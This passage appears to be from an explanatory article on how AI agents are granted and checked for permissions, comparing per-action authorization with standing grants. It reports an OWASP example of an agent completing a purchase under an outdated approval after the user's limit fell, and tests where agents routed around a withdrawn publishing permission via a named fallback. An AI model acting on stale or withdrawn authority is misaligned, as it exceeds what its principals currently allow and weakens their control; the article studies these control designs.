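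Some security researchers would remove most standing permissions rather than look for the right interval. Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should authorize each action individually instead of extending broad trust in advance. They favor deciding when the agent calls a tool, because only then can the system consider together who is asking, what they want, and where the instructions came from.

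OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, similarly warns about what it calls workflow authorization drift. In its example, as Shajari describes it, an agent gets approval for a purchase, the user's spending limit then falls, and the agent completes the purchase under the earlier approval. OWASP recommends reauthorizing each action and limiting permissions by task and time.

Supporters of this approach see only a downside to idle permissions. If the assistant's permission had not existed between tasks, nobody would have had to remember to revoke it after the office move.

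The main practical objection is that unattended work stalls. When Claude Code runs without a user present and no one has set a permission mode, it starts in manual mode and refuses any action that needs approval unless a saved rule or a program approves it. Someone who wants an agent to work overnight therefore has to make some decisions in advance.

A refusal need not end the job if someone has authorized an alternative in advance. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the owner silently withdrew permission to publish code to customers. In 11 of 12 runs across three of the models, the agent then published to a separate test area because its instructions named it as a fallback.

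Deciding each time also requires a person or program to make the decision. A person would have to review more requests, and the people in Anthropic's test stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. A program needs a policy, which stays in force from one action to the next. Santos-Grueiro's check at the moment of action accepts an "Allow Always" rule as a source of approval, provided the system uses the rule's recorded scope to determine whether it covers the exact action.

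Suppose the company had replaced the assistant's permission with a service that issued a five-minute permission whenever the assistant needed to email a supplier. In August the service would still have issued one, because its policy still allowed the assistant to email suppliers. The five-minute limit would help if someone stole the permission, but it wouldn't correct an outdated policy, so the company would still have to decide how often to review that policy.

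But it might have fewer things to review. Suppose 20 policies replace 1,000 separate grants, each policy covering 50. If a policy puts 50 times as much harm at stake as a single grant and takes as much work to review, the inspection formula calls for reviewing it about seven times as often (√50). Total reviews would still fall by about 86 percent. The saving in work would be smaller if reviewing a policy that covers 50 jobs takes longer than reviewing a permission for one.
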